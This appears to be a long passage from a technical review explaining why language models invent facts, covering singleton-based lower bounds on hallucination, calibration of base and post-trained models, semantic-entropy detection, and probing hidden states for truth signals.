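The method works for any distribution of species, provided the observations are independent draws. From a million observations, it estimates the missing mass to within about 0.6 percentage points, with 99% confidence. For a language model, the observations are statements of fact in the training data, and a fact that appears exactly once is called a singleton fact, or monofact.

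Some facts appear only once even in a corpus the size of the web. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers work hard to remove duplicates, and that public meeting notes and similar posts are full of unremarkable details that nobody repeats. Many kinds of data also follow power laws, in which a roughly constant fraction of items appears once however large the collection grows, so adding data also adds items that appear only once.

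### The first bound

A calibrated model gives unseen statements, as a group, about as much probability as they have in real text. That amount is the missing mass. False statements vastly outnumber true ones among them, and the training data don't show which are which, so almost all of this probability falls on falsehoods. In its simplest form, the bound that Kalai and Vempala derive from this holds with 99% confidence:

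$$\text{invention rate} \ \ge\ \text{singleton share} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents, each containing at most one fact. Suppose half of the lunch reports in a million documents are singletons. If each person could have eaten any of 1,000 dishes at any of 1,000 restaurants, there are about a million false reports for every true one. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model would invent at least 49% of its lunch reports.

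No proof could raise this minimum by much under the same assumptions. Kalai and Vempala describe a learner that memorizes every fact in its training data. It usually repeats one of these facts at random, but with a probability equal to the singleton share, it writes a random unseen statement. This learner would be useless as a writer, but it is close to perfectly calibrated, and its invention rate never exceeds the singleton share.

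The number of singleton facts matters because it gives an estimate of how many other facts never appeared in the corpus. The learner just described has memorized every singleton, so those are not the facts it gets wrong. Real models, however, also fail to retain much of what appears only once in their training text, as Wei and colleagues' experiments with inserted passages suggest, so their invention rates can be well above the minimum.

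The bound also assumes regularity, meaning that after training, every unseen statement is about equally likely to be true and about equally likely to come up in future text. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, drop the assumption about future text. The correction for the ratio of facts to falsehoods then grows with the size of the corpus, and for a large corpus the bound no longer guarantees any invention. In the lunch example, this correction alone would cancel the singleton share of one half at about 1,700 documents. They also distinguish the claim that a calibrated model must invent something from the easily confused claim that it invents at a rate close to the missing mass.

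### From writing text to sorting it

Kalai and colleagues later derived the bound from a more general result, which relates writing to a classification task they call Is-It-Valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. The task is to label each text as valid or not. Half of the texts are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random.

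Any language model can do this sorting. Write $\hat p(x)$ for the probability the model gives to a text $x$, and $p(x)$ for its probability in the source of the training data. Label a text valid if $\hat p(x)$ is above $1/|E|$, and an error otherwise. For every base model trained on error-free data,

$$\text{err} \ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The left side is the probability that a text written by the model is an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items the model sorts wrongly. The term $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term $\delta$, a simple measure of miscalibration, is the difference between how often the model writes a text above the threshold and how often real text is one of those texts.

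The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately:

- **An error above the threshold.** Each error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the sorting task, so mislabeling it adds that much to the misclassification rate. But the model writes this text with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much.
- **A valid text below the threshold.** Twice the misclassification from these texts equals the share of real text below the threshold. The model's own output falls below the threshold about equally often, with a difference of at most $\delta$. Valid texts can account for only $|V|/|E|$ of that output, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest must be errors.

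Adding the two parts gives the inequality. It can be checked on a single person's birthday, with one right date and 364 wrong ones.

| How the model spreads its probability | Misclassification rate | δ | Minimum from the inequality | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 365 dates | 0.500 | 0 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| All on the right date | 0 | 0 | None | 0% |
| All on one wrong date | 0.501 | 1 | 0% | 100% |

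For the model that spreads its probability evenly, the minimum is almost exactly the real error rate. The last row shows that a badly calibrated model can be wrong every time, even though miscalibration removes the guarantee that it will make errors.

In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Vempala summarized the result as "if you can't distinguish valid from invalid, you will hallucinate". He added that this summary is incomplete, because a model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. The result includes correction terms that account for that case.

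The same inequality covers errors unrelated to missing facts. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, completing "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He". Both end in "out of", so the model can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however often both appear in its training data. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got the right answer.

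### Why training keeps δ small

The inequality is weak if $\delta$ is large, but Kalai and colleagues use the training loss to explain why we should expect it to be small. If real text is above the threshold 60% of the time, but the model's output only 50% of the time, $\delta$ is 0.1. Multiplying the model's probability for every text above the threshold by 1.5, then rescaling all the probabilities so that they add up to one, would put 60% of the model's probability above the threshold and lower its average loss per text by 0.02.

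In general, $\delta$ is the size of the loss's slope at the point where this adjustment begins. If the slope isn't zero, a small adjustment in one direction or the other lowers the loss. Training favors changes that lower the loss, so it should leave $\delta$ small if the network is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment.

A small $\delta$ is a weak requirement, since a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a $\delta$ of zero without having learned anything. Common measures of calibration compare probabilities at many levels, whereas $\delta$ uses a single threshold. Anyone with the training data and the model's probabilities could estimate $\delta$ by comparing the shares of training texts and generated texts above the threshold. Published measurements of base models, mostly on multiple-choice questions, tend to show good calibration.

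### Birthdays in numbers

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turn the inequality into a bound based on singletons. Each prompt asks for one fact, such as a person's birthday, and the right answer was originally picked at random from a fixed list. The training data sometimes give the answer and sometimes "I don't know". Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $\text{sr}$ the number of singletons divided by $N$, leaving out the examples that say "I don't know". If every prompt has at least $|E_c|$ possible wrong answers, then with 99% confidence

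$$\text{err} \ \ge\ \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

The main step of the proof is to treat a birthday that never appears in the training data as if it were drawn after training ended. This is allowed because the finished model can't depend on that date. Whichever dates the model accepts as valid, its expected misclassification rate for that person is then one half. The minimum is twice this rate, so each such person adds their full share of future text to it. Together these shares make up the missing mass, which can be estimated from the singletons.

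Suppose 20% of the training examples are singletons, each person has 364 wrong dates and $\delta$ is zero. The same theorem also gives an upper limit, based on a calibrated learner that memorizes everything it has seen and guesses the rest.

| Training examples | Subtracted for sampling error | Minimum error rate | The memorizing learner stays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | None | 24.1% |
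| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The figure for a million examples is lower because the proof subtracts a generous margin for an unlucky sample, which is larger when there are fewer examples. It doesn't mean that models with less data invent less. With enough examples, both limits come close to the singleton share of 20%.

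The earlier bound would be of no use here because it subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to falsehoods, which for birthdays is 300/364, or 82 percentage points. The newer theorem subtracts 2/364, about half a point, so it also applies to facts with only a few hundred alternatives.

### How much the premises matter

The theorems assume perfect training data to keep the setting simple and to show that invention arises even without errors in the corpus. Real training data contain errors, and a model trained on them will probably make more errors, since it can also reproduce some of the falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reject the idea that cleaning the corpus and adding admissions of ignorance would solve most of the problem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version published in *Nature*.

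A base model learns how often admissions of ignorance occur, which limits how much they help. Say half of the training examples about birthdays read "I don't know". For a person missing from the data, a calibrated model writes "I don't know" half the time and makes up a date the other half. To avoid inventing anything, it would have to write "I don't know" whenever it lacked the date, but the people who wrote the training text didn't decide when to write it based on what a future model would have stored.

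The premise that facts follow no pattern is more restrictive. If someone eats the same lunch at the same place every day, a model can learn the habit and guess correctly. One fact can also imply another. If Alexa Wilkins had that sandwich at Salumeria, she has been to Salumeria. Kalai and Vempala concede that real text might allow a lower minimum rate than their simplified world, for example because each document contains several facts. Where facts recur, the bound allows a rate near zero. As Kalai and colleagues note, language models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which all appear many times in the training data.

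The theorems also simplify the role of prompts. The 2024 bound does not include them, and the later theorem assumes that prompts in use come from the same distribution as prompts in training. But users can ask for things that have no true answer. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that begins by announcing the names of "The 15 Elves of San Salami". Such prompts should make invention more common than the theorems require.

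### Models that never invent

Some models escape the bound and make no errors, but they fail at the task of pretraining. Suppose a model only copies random examples from an error-free corpus, and 20% of the facts in future text are missing from that corpus. The model then puts all its probability on texts that cover only 80% of what people will write, so its $\delta$ is about 0.2, which cancels the minimum of 0.2. It also assigns zero probability to every new text, which makes its loss infinite. A model that always outputs "I don't know" has a $\delta$ close to one, because people rarely write only those words.

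A predictor that exactly matched the probabilities of the real source of text would not make mistakes either, because the source contains none in this idealized setting. It would assign probability to Alexa Wilkins's real lunch and none to the false alternatives, but no realistic amount of training data could produce such a predictor.

Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that these errors are inevitable only for base models. A system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator could answer whatever they cover and output "I don't know" for everything else. It would never invent anything, but it would predict ordinary text very poorly. Post-training can also move a model away from calibration, so the theorem doesn't apply to an assistant in the same way.

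The result would still hold if a model had some internal record of which facts it has stored. Kalai and Vempala cite evidence that models can often recognize their own inventions. They see no conflict with their result, because even an ideal predictor would write false reports about people's lunches if it were built only to match the distribution of text. The theorems concern how often a base model invents, and they do not address whether its inventions can be detected from its probabilities or activations.

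### Why the bound leaves out references

Invented references are among the best-known errors of language models, but Kalai and Vempala conclude that their bound gives no reason to expect them. Authors and institutions want people to notice their publications, so even an uncited paper usually appears on its author's CV, an institutional page and several indexes. Few references should therefore be singletons, except those to papers published in the last day or so. The bound applies to each type of fact separately, so the minimum can be high for lunches and almost zero for article titles in the same corpus.

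They suggest that invented references may come partly from limited capacity, because a model's parameters have to store much besides titles. This fits the finding that larger models give more accurate references. If the correct reference appears in the training data, a program can also look it up there while the model writes, without any outside source of facts. That remedy wouldn't work for lunches. Their argument works best for titles, since page ranges and volume numbers appear in fewer places.

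### Tests with a controlled share of singletons

Testing the bound on a large commercial model is difficult because it requires counting the facts in the training data and measuring calibration over meanings rather than words. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, instead built datasets with a controlled share of singletons. They used the bound as a guide to which quantities should rise and fall together, and did not try to confirm its exact value.

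Most of their models were bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film records from IMDb, which listed an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 more. A bigram model can join the start of one record to the end of another, producing a plausible film that doesn't exist. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%.

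The invention rate was only about half the singleton share. This is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration rose along with the singletons. Bigram models are far cruder than the networks people use, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated models. They took a trained bigram model and counted the pairs of items in a randomly chosen part of its training data a second time. Recounting 312 records, about 6% of the data, halved the invention rate in some cases, and the effect was largest where singletons were common. Recounting the whole dataset changed nothing, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities the same.

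They also tested the idea on neural networks, using two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2. None was a chat assistant, and all learned 10,000 synthetic biographies by next-token prediction. In the small T5 model, with 27.65% singletons, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training reduced inventions by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but it would have kept improving without the repetition.

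GPT-2 is closer in design to today's base models, and its gain was only 8–10%. The effect of timing was also reversed, with repetition helping early in training but making GPT-2 invent more at the end. Repeating examples at both stages did not help any of the models. Miao and Kearns suggest that the two designs absorb repeated examples differently, but they did not test this.

Part of the improvement in accuracy may come from a loss of variety. A model that has seen some true biographies ten times as often will write them more often, and each one counts as correct. Miao and Kearns warn about this, and about the risk that too much repetition weakens a model's ability to learn general rules.

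### Singletons and scientific discovery

A model makes a discovery when it produces a true statement that is missing from its training data. Under the original assumptions, it almost never does this, because it has no basis for preferring the unseen truths to the far more numerous unseen falsehoods. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) changes this by adding a "frontier" of candidates that the known facts make plausible but don't settle. If a candidate on the frontier has a 50% chance of being true, the model should produce one discovery for each frontier falsehood. At 10%, it should produce one discovery for every nine frontier falsehoods. A higher share of singletons should increase the number of both discoveries and frontier falsehoods.

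They tested the prediction by further training two post-trained models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, on scientific data. In materials science, a model received a set of chemical elements and some target properties and had to give the exact formula. The training formulas came from a November 2024 snapshot of a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in the September 2025 snapshot. A singleton was a combination of elements that occurred only once in the training set. In genomics, a model had to find a single edit to a stretch of DNA that would produce a given pattern of activity.

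In both fields, models trained on more singletons made more discoveries. For gpt-oss-20b, the researchers also counted false formulas, using held-out materials from the same snapshot as the training data. Discoveries and false formulas increased together, as expected from the missing-mass argument. This evidence is indirect for base models because of the earlier post-training and because chemical formulas, unlike birthdays, follow patterns.

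To separate the effect of singletons from that of more varied data, Uzunoglu and colleagues fixed the number of element combinations at 5,000 in a set of 10,000 examples. Discoveries still rose as the singleton share went from 0% to 40%. But the number of examples for each of the other combinations also rose, from two to six, and this deeper coverage might have contributed to the increase in discoveries.

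They also tested the role of calibration by training on the same data three or five times instead of once. Calibration error then rose with the share of singletons, and the number of discoveries no longer did.

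## Whether the model's probabilities show when it is guessing

A program that runs a base model can record the probability of each token the model writes. A screenshot in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), a paper on detecting invented content, shows OpenAI's web interface for GPT-3 displaying these probabilities. If true details always had high probabilities and invented ones always had low probabilities, readers could use these numbers to tell them apart, which they can't do from the text alone.

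### Why a low probability can mislead

A token can have a low probability for reasons unrelated to truth. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of uncertainty that are combined in a token's probability. A model writing a biography may be uncertain about what to mention next (the year of graduation or the field of study), how to word it ("art" or "painting"), or the fact itself (whether the person studied painting or sculpture). Only the last kind affects whether the sentence will be true.

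Suppose the text so far is "She graduated in", and the model gives 0.40 to "1895", 0.30 to "painting", 0.20 to "art" and 0.10 to "sculpture". The word "painting" has a probability of only 0.30, but "art" would mean much the same here, and "1895" would start a different claim. Fadeeva and colleagues correct for this by adding up the probabilities of all words with the same meaning, then dividing by the total for all words that make the same kind of claim:

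$$\frac{0.30+0.20}{0.30+0.20+0.10}=0.83$$

A separate language model sorts the words into the groups. In a generated biography of Madonna, raw probabilities flagged a correct statement, while the corrected score flagged the false number of Grammy awards. The paper's examples include text from Vicuna 13B, a post-trained chat model.

A high token probability can also mislead. In the painter's biography, "Art" was almost certain after "the Slade School of Fine", although the claim that she studied there was a guess.

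Combining the probabilities of an answer's tokens into one number only partly solves the problem. Multiplying them penalizes long answers, so researchers often average them instead. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that this average was fairly well calibrated for three base models answering trivia questions, and less so for their post-trained versions. When the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored answers written by its post-trained version, the typical gap between average probability and accuracy was 3 percentage points on the trivia questions, but 25 points on a set of real Google queries and 30 on a third set. The average therefore carries some information about truth, but the same value can correspond to different levels of accuracy on different sets of questions.

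### Grouping answers by meaning

To separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording, a program can run the model many times on the same prompt and group the answers by meaning. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025) uses this measure in the most extensive study of base models so far.

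Here are three possible results of asking a model ten times where the Yorkshire painter was born.

| Ten samples | Semantic confidence | Semantic entropy | One of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different towns | 10% | 3.32 bits | "She was born in Hull." |
| Leeds four times, York three, Hull twice, Whitby once | 40% | 1.85 bits | "She was born in Hull." |
| Leeds ten times, in various wordings | 100% | 0 bits | "She was a native of Leeds." |

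Every sample is a flat statement of fact, and a reader who sees only one of them can't tell which row it came from.

Semantic entropy, the other measure in the table, takes all the groups into account. It equals $-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* on post-trained Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, with ten samples per question. They put two answers in the same group if another language model judged that each implied the other.

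They then measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Assigning scores at random would achieve 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Semantic entropy achieved 0.790 on average, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wordings. Some of its mistakes came from how it grouped answers. When Llama 2 dated the launch of a television service sometimes to "1998" and sometimes to "1 October 1998", the method counted these as different answers and raised a false alarm.

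The number of samples also affects the estimate. If a model would name Leeds 40% of the time, the share of Leeds answers has a standard error of about 15 percentage points with ten samples and about 7 with fifty. Ten samples also can't give a semantic confidence below 10%, however widely the model spreads its probability.

### Base models and calibration

If 40% of a model's samples name Leeds, we can conclude that Leeds has a 40% chance of being right only if the model is calibrated.

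The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to answers with how often those answers were correct. It used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional subjects. Each answer was a single letter, so differences in wording didn't matter. The report grouped the answer options by probability and measured the share that were correct in each group. For the base model, this share closely matched the probability, so the model was well calibrated. The match was much worse after post-training, which included reinforcement learning from human feedback.

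Newer open models show the same contrast. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with versions post-trained to follow instructions. On MMLU, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 1.2 to 22.3 percentage points for Mistral 7B, although accuracy stayed at about 60%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap rose from 0.5 to 5.9 points. The increases were smaller on a set of school science questions.

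Proskurina and colleagues also prompted the models to estimate how likely their answers were to be correct. The Mistral base model's estimates averaged 85% on MMLU, far above its accuracy. The Qwen2.5 base model's estimates averaged 27% on common-sense questions, though 85% of its answers were correct. A base model generates a confidence figure in the same way as any other text, and the figure can be very different from the probabilities it assigns to its answers. Asking a base model to add a percentage to each claim would therefore not reliably show which claims are invented.

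Nakkiran and colleagues extended the evidence from single letters to open answers. They tested base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two question sets covered general knowledge (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA), and two covered mathematics, one at school level and one at competition level. The researchers asked for answers as a word or short phrase, as a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, as step-by-step reasoning followed by an answer.

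Each prompt began with five example questions and answers in the desired style. The researchers sampled fifty answers per question, for up to 10,000 questions per set. Another language model shortened the full-sentence answers, and for the general knowledge questions it also grouped answers with the same meaning. The researchers checked whether the most common answer was correct, and compared accuracy with semantic confidence across the set. They ran more than 650 such experiments.

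Nearly all the base models tested were well calibrated when they answered in a short phrase or a full sentence. Size made little difference, even down to models with a billion parameters or fewer. A small model is wrong more often, but its samples also disagree more often. Earlier multiple-choice studies, by contrast, found that larger base models were better calibrated.

Many instruction-tuned models were poorly calibrated, usually because their samples agreed more than their accuracy justified. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. On the school problems, their most common final answer was almost always correct, but many samples ended in other answers, so semantic confidence was too low.

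### Why pretraining might produce calibration

Pretraining doesn't explicitly reward a model for matching the agreement among its samples to its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a model without this match could lower its loss. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's samples agree, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could scale down the probability of every wording of that answer to a total of 60% and scale up the probabilities of other answers. The part of the loss that depends on this choice would fall from 0.696 to 0.673 per question. Kalai and colleagues' argument about $\delta$ has the same form, but here the adjustment applies to answers with a particular meaning.

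Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any way of grouping answers, a model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They also prove an approximate version for models that are close to calibrated.

The rest of the explanation is less certain because it assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. A theorem by Jarosław Błasiok and others supports this assumption for an idealized form of training, in which an optimizer finds the best network in a suitable family. Nobody has proved it for large language models.

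The adjustment also has to be easy to learn, and it isn't obvious that it would be for a model that writes one token at a time. To make "Leeds" less likely, the model may have to change the probabilities of its opening words before it has written any town. It can do this only if it can already predict how its answers will divide among the towns. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if it can, a small additional computation is enough to make the adjustment, but they don't prove that the model would learn this computation in training.

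This requirement would explain why step-by-step reasoning disrupts calibration. Before working through a hard problem, a model usually can't predict which final answers it will reach. The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes on the school mathematics problems. They trained a small add-on for each model to predict the distribution of its final answers from the question alone. Where the predictions were accurate, the model was well calibrated. The predictions were poor for step-by-step answers, and for full-sentence answers from the smallest model. These results fit the explanation, but they cover only one family of models and one question set.

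The explanation also predicts that post-training should harm calibration when it replaces the next-token loss. Some post-training uses the same loss on example dialogues, while other methods, such as reinforcement learning, reward preferred answers instead. Nakkiran and colleagues compared the Mistral 7B base model, a version trained on example dialogues, and the same version after further training on preferences between answers. The version trained on preferences was badly calibrated, and the other two were better.

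The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A model can also appear well calibrated across a question set because overconfidence on some questions cancels out underconfidence on others. This could hide the overconfidence that Zucchet and colleagues found about people missing from the training data. Such people might make up only a small part of a trivia benchmark, but a model is most likely to invent details about them.

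### Asking who wrote the paper

A program can also check a claim by prompting the model with a related question. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to computer science references. When asked repeatedly who wrote a paper, the model should give the same names if the paper is real and it has stored the details. If it invented the title, it has no stored authors to reproduce, so the names may change between answers.

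The researchers asked six post-trained models for five titles on each of 200 topics and searched the web for each title. GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6%, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 76.7%. They then asked each model in three separate sessions who had written each of its papers, and used the same model to estimate how much the lists of authors overlapped. For "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", one model listed Mark Braverman and three co-authors in one session and three entirely different people in another.

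The author test scored 0.878 for GPT-4 on the same scale as before, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Asking GPT-4 ten times whether the paper existed scored about the same, at 0.887. Asking about authors worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, partly because they often answered "yes" to a direct question if the title sounded plausible. Combining the two methods gave the best results. Neither method worked well for the smaller Llama 2 models.

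A model can name the same authors each time for a work it invented. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test can also reject a real paper if the model has stored its title but not its authors. Agrawal and colleagues called their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive".

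These models are now old, but repetition still helps identify real references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) gave ten commercial models the same requests for references three times each. Database searches confirmed 88.9% of the references that a model gave in at least two runs, and 95.6% of those that at least three different models gave. Filtering by repetition is useful for building a reading list, but a reference that appears only once can still be real.

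### From short answers to documents

Even perfect calibration would not identify the false statements in a document. If a model gives a hundred answers with 90% semantic confidence, about ten of them will be wrong, but all hundred will have the same confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues also measured calibration only for the most common answer, whereas a generated biography contains a single random draw, which may be Hull even when most samples give Leeds. They consider calibration across all possible answers too strong a property to expect in general, so if 20% of samples give Hull, it doesn't necessarily have a 20% chance of being right.

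This information also isn't in the document. Someone with access to the model has to run it again, which a reader of the finished article usually can't do. Checking an article with forty claims, at ten samples per claim, would require 400 extra answers.

Longer texts are also harder to compare. When Farquhar and colleagues generated biographies with GPT-4, resampling a sentence often changed its subject, for example from the person's family to their profession, which gave little evidence about whether the original sentence was true. So they split the biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and compared them with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true, but it required several extra steps and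 a post-trained model.

Asking a base model separate questions also keeps the claim out of the prompt. A fair test requires this, because new continuations of a text that already contains "Hull" will tend to agree with it.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared several ways of scoring claims in long answers. One simple method generates the whole answer several times, then measures how strongly each new version supports each original claim. It did at least as well as the more complicated methods. A claim can score low even when the model isn't guessing, since a new version of the painter's biography might just leave out her birthplace. For documents written by base models, there is no calibration study comparable to Nakkiran and colleagues' study of short answers.

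Samples can also agree on a wrong answer, for instance when the model has learned a common misconception or a strong but misleading association. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small post-trained Qwen model. The model's sampled answers to a mathematics question were wrong, but they agreed, so its semantic uncertainty was low. Yet its hidden state (the internal activations at a given layer and position) was close to a pattern associated with uncertainty.

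## Whether the model's internal activations separate true from invented

A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one position in the text. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. The model computes its next-token probabilities directly from only one of these lists, the one for the last token at the last layer. The other lists could therefore differ between a remembered birthplace and a guessed one even if the sentence and its probabilities look the same.

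To look for such a difference, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. They run the model on statements whose truth they have already checked, record the hidden state $h$ for each one, and choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far a hidden state lies along it. But a probe will use anything that differs between the two groups. If the true statements happen to be shorter, it may learn to measure length.

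An internal marker has to meet three conditions. The hidden states must contain a signal that differs between true and invented statements. The signal must track truth itself rather than something that often goes with it, such as the fame of the person described. It must also affect what the model writes. An engineer with access to the activations could use a truth signal that did not affect the output, but a reader who has only the finished document could not.

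### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Base models contain a signal for whether a name is familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find it in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Because only a few are active at a time, many directions correspond to something a person can recognize.

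The researchers had the base model complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They dropped the rest. For each direction, they compared how often it was active on the last token of known and unknown names, and picked the directions that separated the two groups well in all four categories.

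One of these directions is active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The same pair distinguishes the film *12 Angry Men* from a nonexistent "20 Angry Men", and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from "Turquoise Submarine". The best directions were in the middle layers. The direction for unfamiliar names was also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ends. Ferrando and colleagues found similar directions in Llama 3.1 8B.

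They then tested the chat version of Gemma 2, which post-training had taught to decline some questions. They steered it by adding a multiple of one direction to its hidden states as it processed a question. With the unfamiliar-name direction added, the 2-billion-parameter model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and even a question about a well-known basketball player. With the familiar-name direction added, it made up facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had declined to answer a question about without steering. Both directions came from the base model, so post-training seems to have taught the model to use an existing signal to decline questions.

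This signal, though, concerns the name and not any particular claim about the person. When a model writes about the little-known Yorkshire painter, it computes the hidden state at her name before it writes a birthplace. Later words do not change that state, so the signal is the same whether the program then draws Leeds or Hull. It can indicate that the next details are probably guesses, but it can't identify which guesses happen to be right.

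### Answers that never appear in a thousand samples

Some studies find more factual information in a model's hidden states than in its output. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by taking every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question and counting how often each scoring method ranked the correct one higher. Some methods used only the model's probabilities, while another used a probe on the hidden states.

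In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Candidate answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
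| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The main study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The models were post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The probe beat every method based on probabilities for all three models and all four types of question, by a relative margin of 40% on average. For example, a 40% margin would mean that the probe ordered 70% of pairs correctly and the best other method 50%. The margin was 57% for Gemma and 48% for Mistral but only 14% for Llama. In a smaller test, it was 12.5% for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

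All 1,000 samples were wrong for 56% of the questions. The researchers added the correct answer to the candidates by hand, and in 9% of questions the probe ranked it above every wrong answer although the model had never written it. Semantic confidence could not have revealed these answers because it depends on agreement among samples. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

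A probe trained on labeled answers might learn facts from the labels instead of reading them from the model. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues used test questions about people and things that did not appear in the training questions.

A model's hidden states can hold a correct answer that its output doesn't show, but the size of this effect varied fourfold between the three models in the main study.

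### Easy and hard test statements

Most studies of probes report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the share of true-false pairs that a detector puts in the right order. Semantic entropy's 0.790 is also an AUROC. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.3. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

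The score depends heavily on which false statements the researchers use. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) repeated an influential 2023 experiment by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell on two base models, Llama 2 7B and OPT-6.7B. The researchers trained a probe to classify sentences as true or false on five topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and then tested it on a sixth. At its best layer, the probe was right 83% of the time for Llama 2 and 71% for OPT, close to the original results.

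But many of the false sentences were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", because Azaria and Mitchell had produced most of them by replacing part of a true sentence with a random alternative. A language model would hardly ever write such a sentence, so a probe could do well by detecting text to which the model assigns a low probability. That would not help it detect invented details, since models are designed to write probable text. The test also included facts that the models may never have stored.

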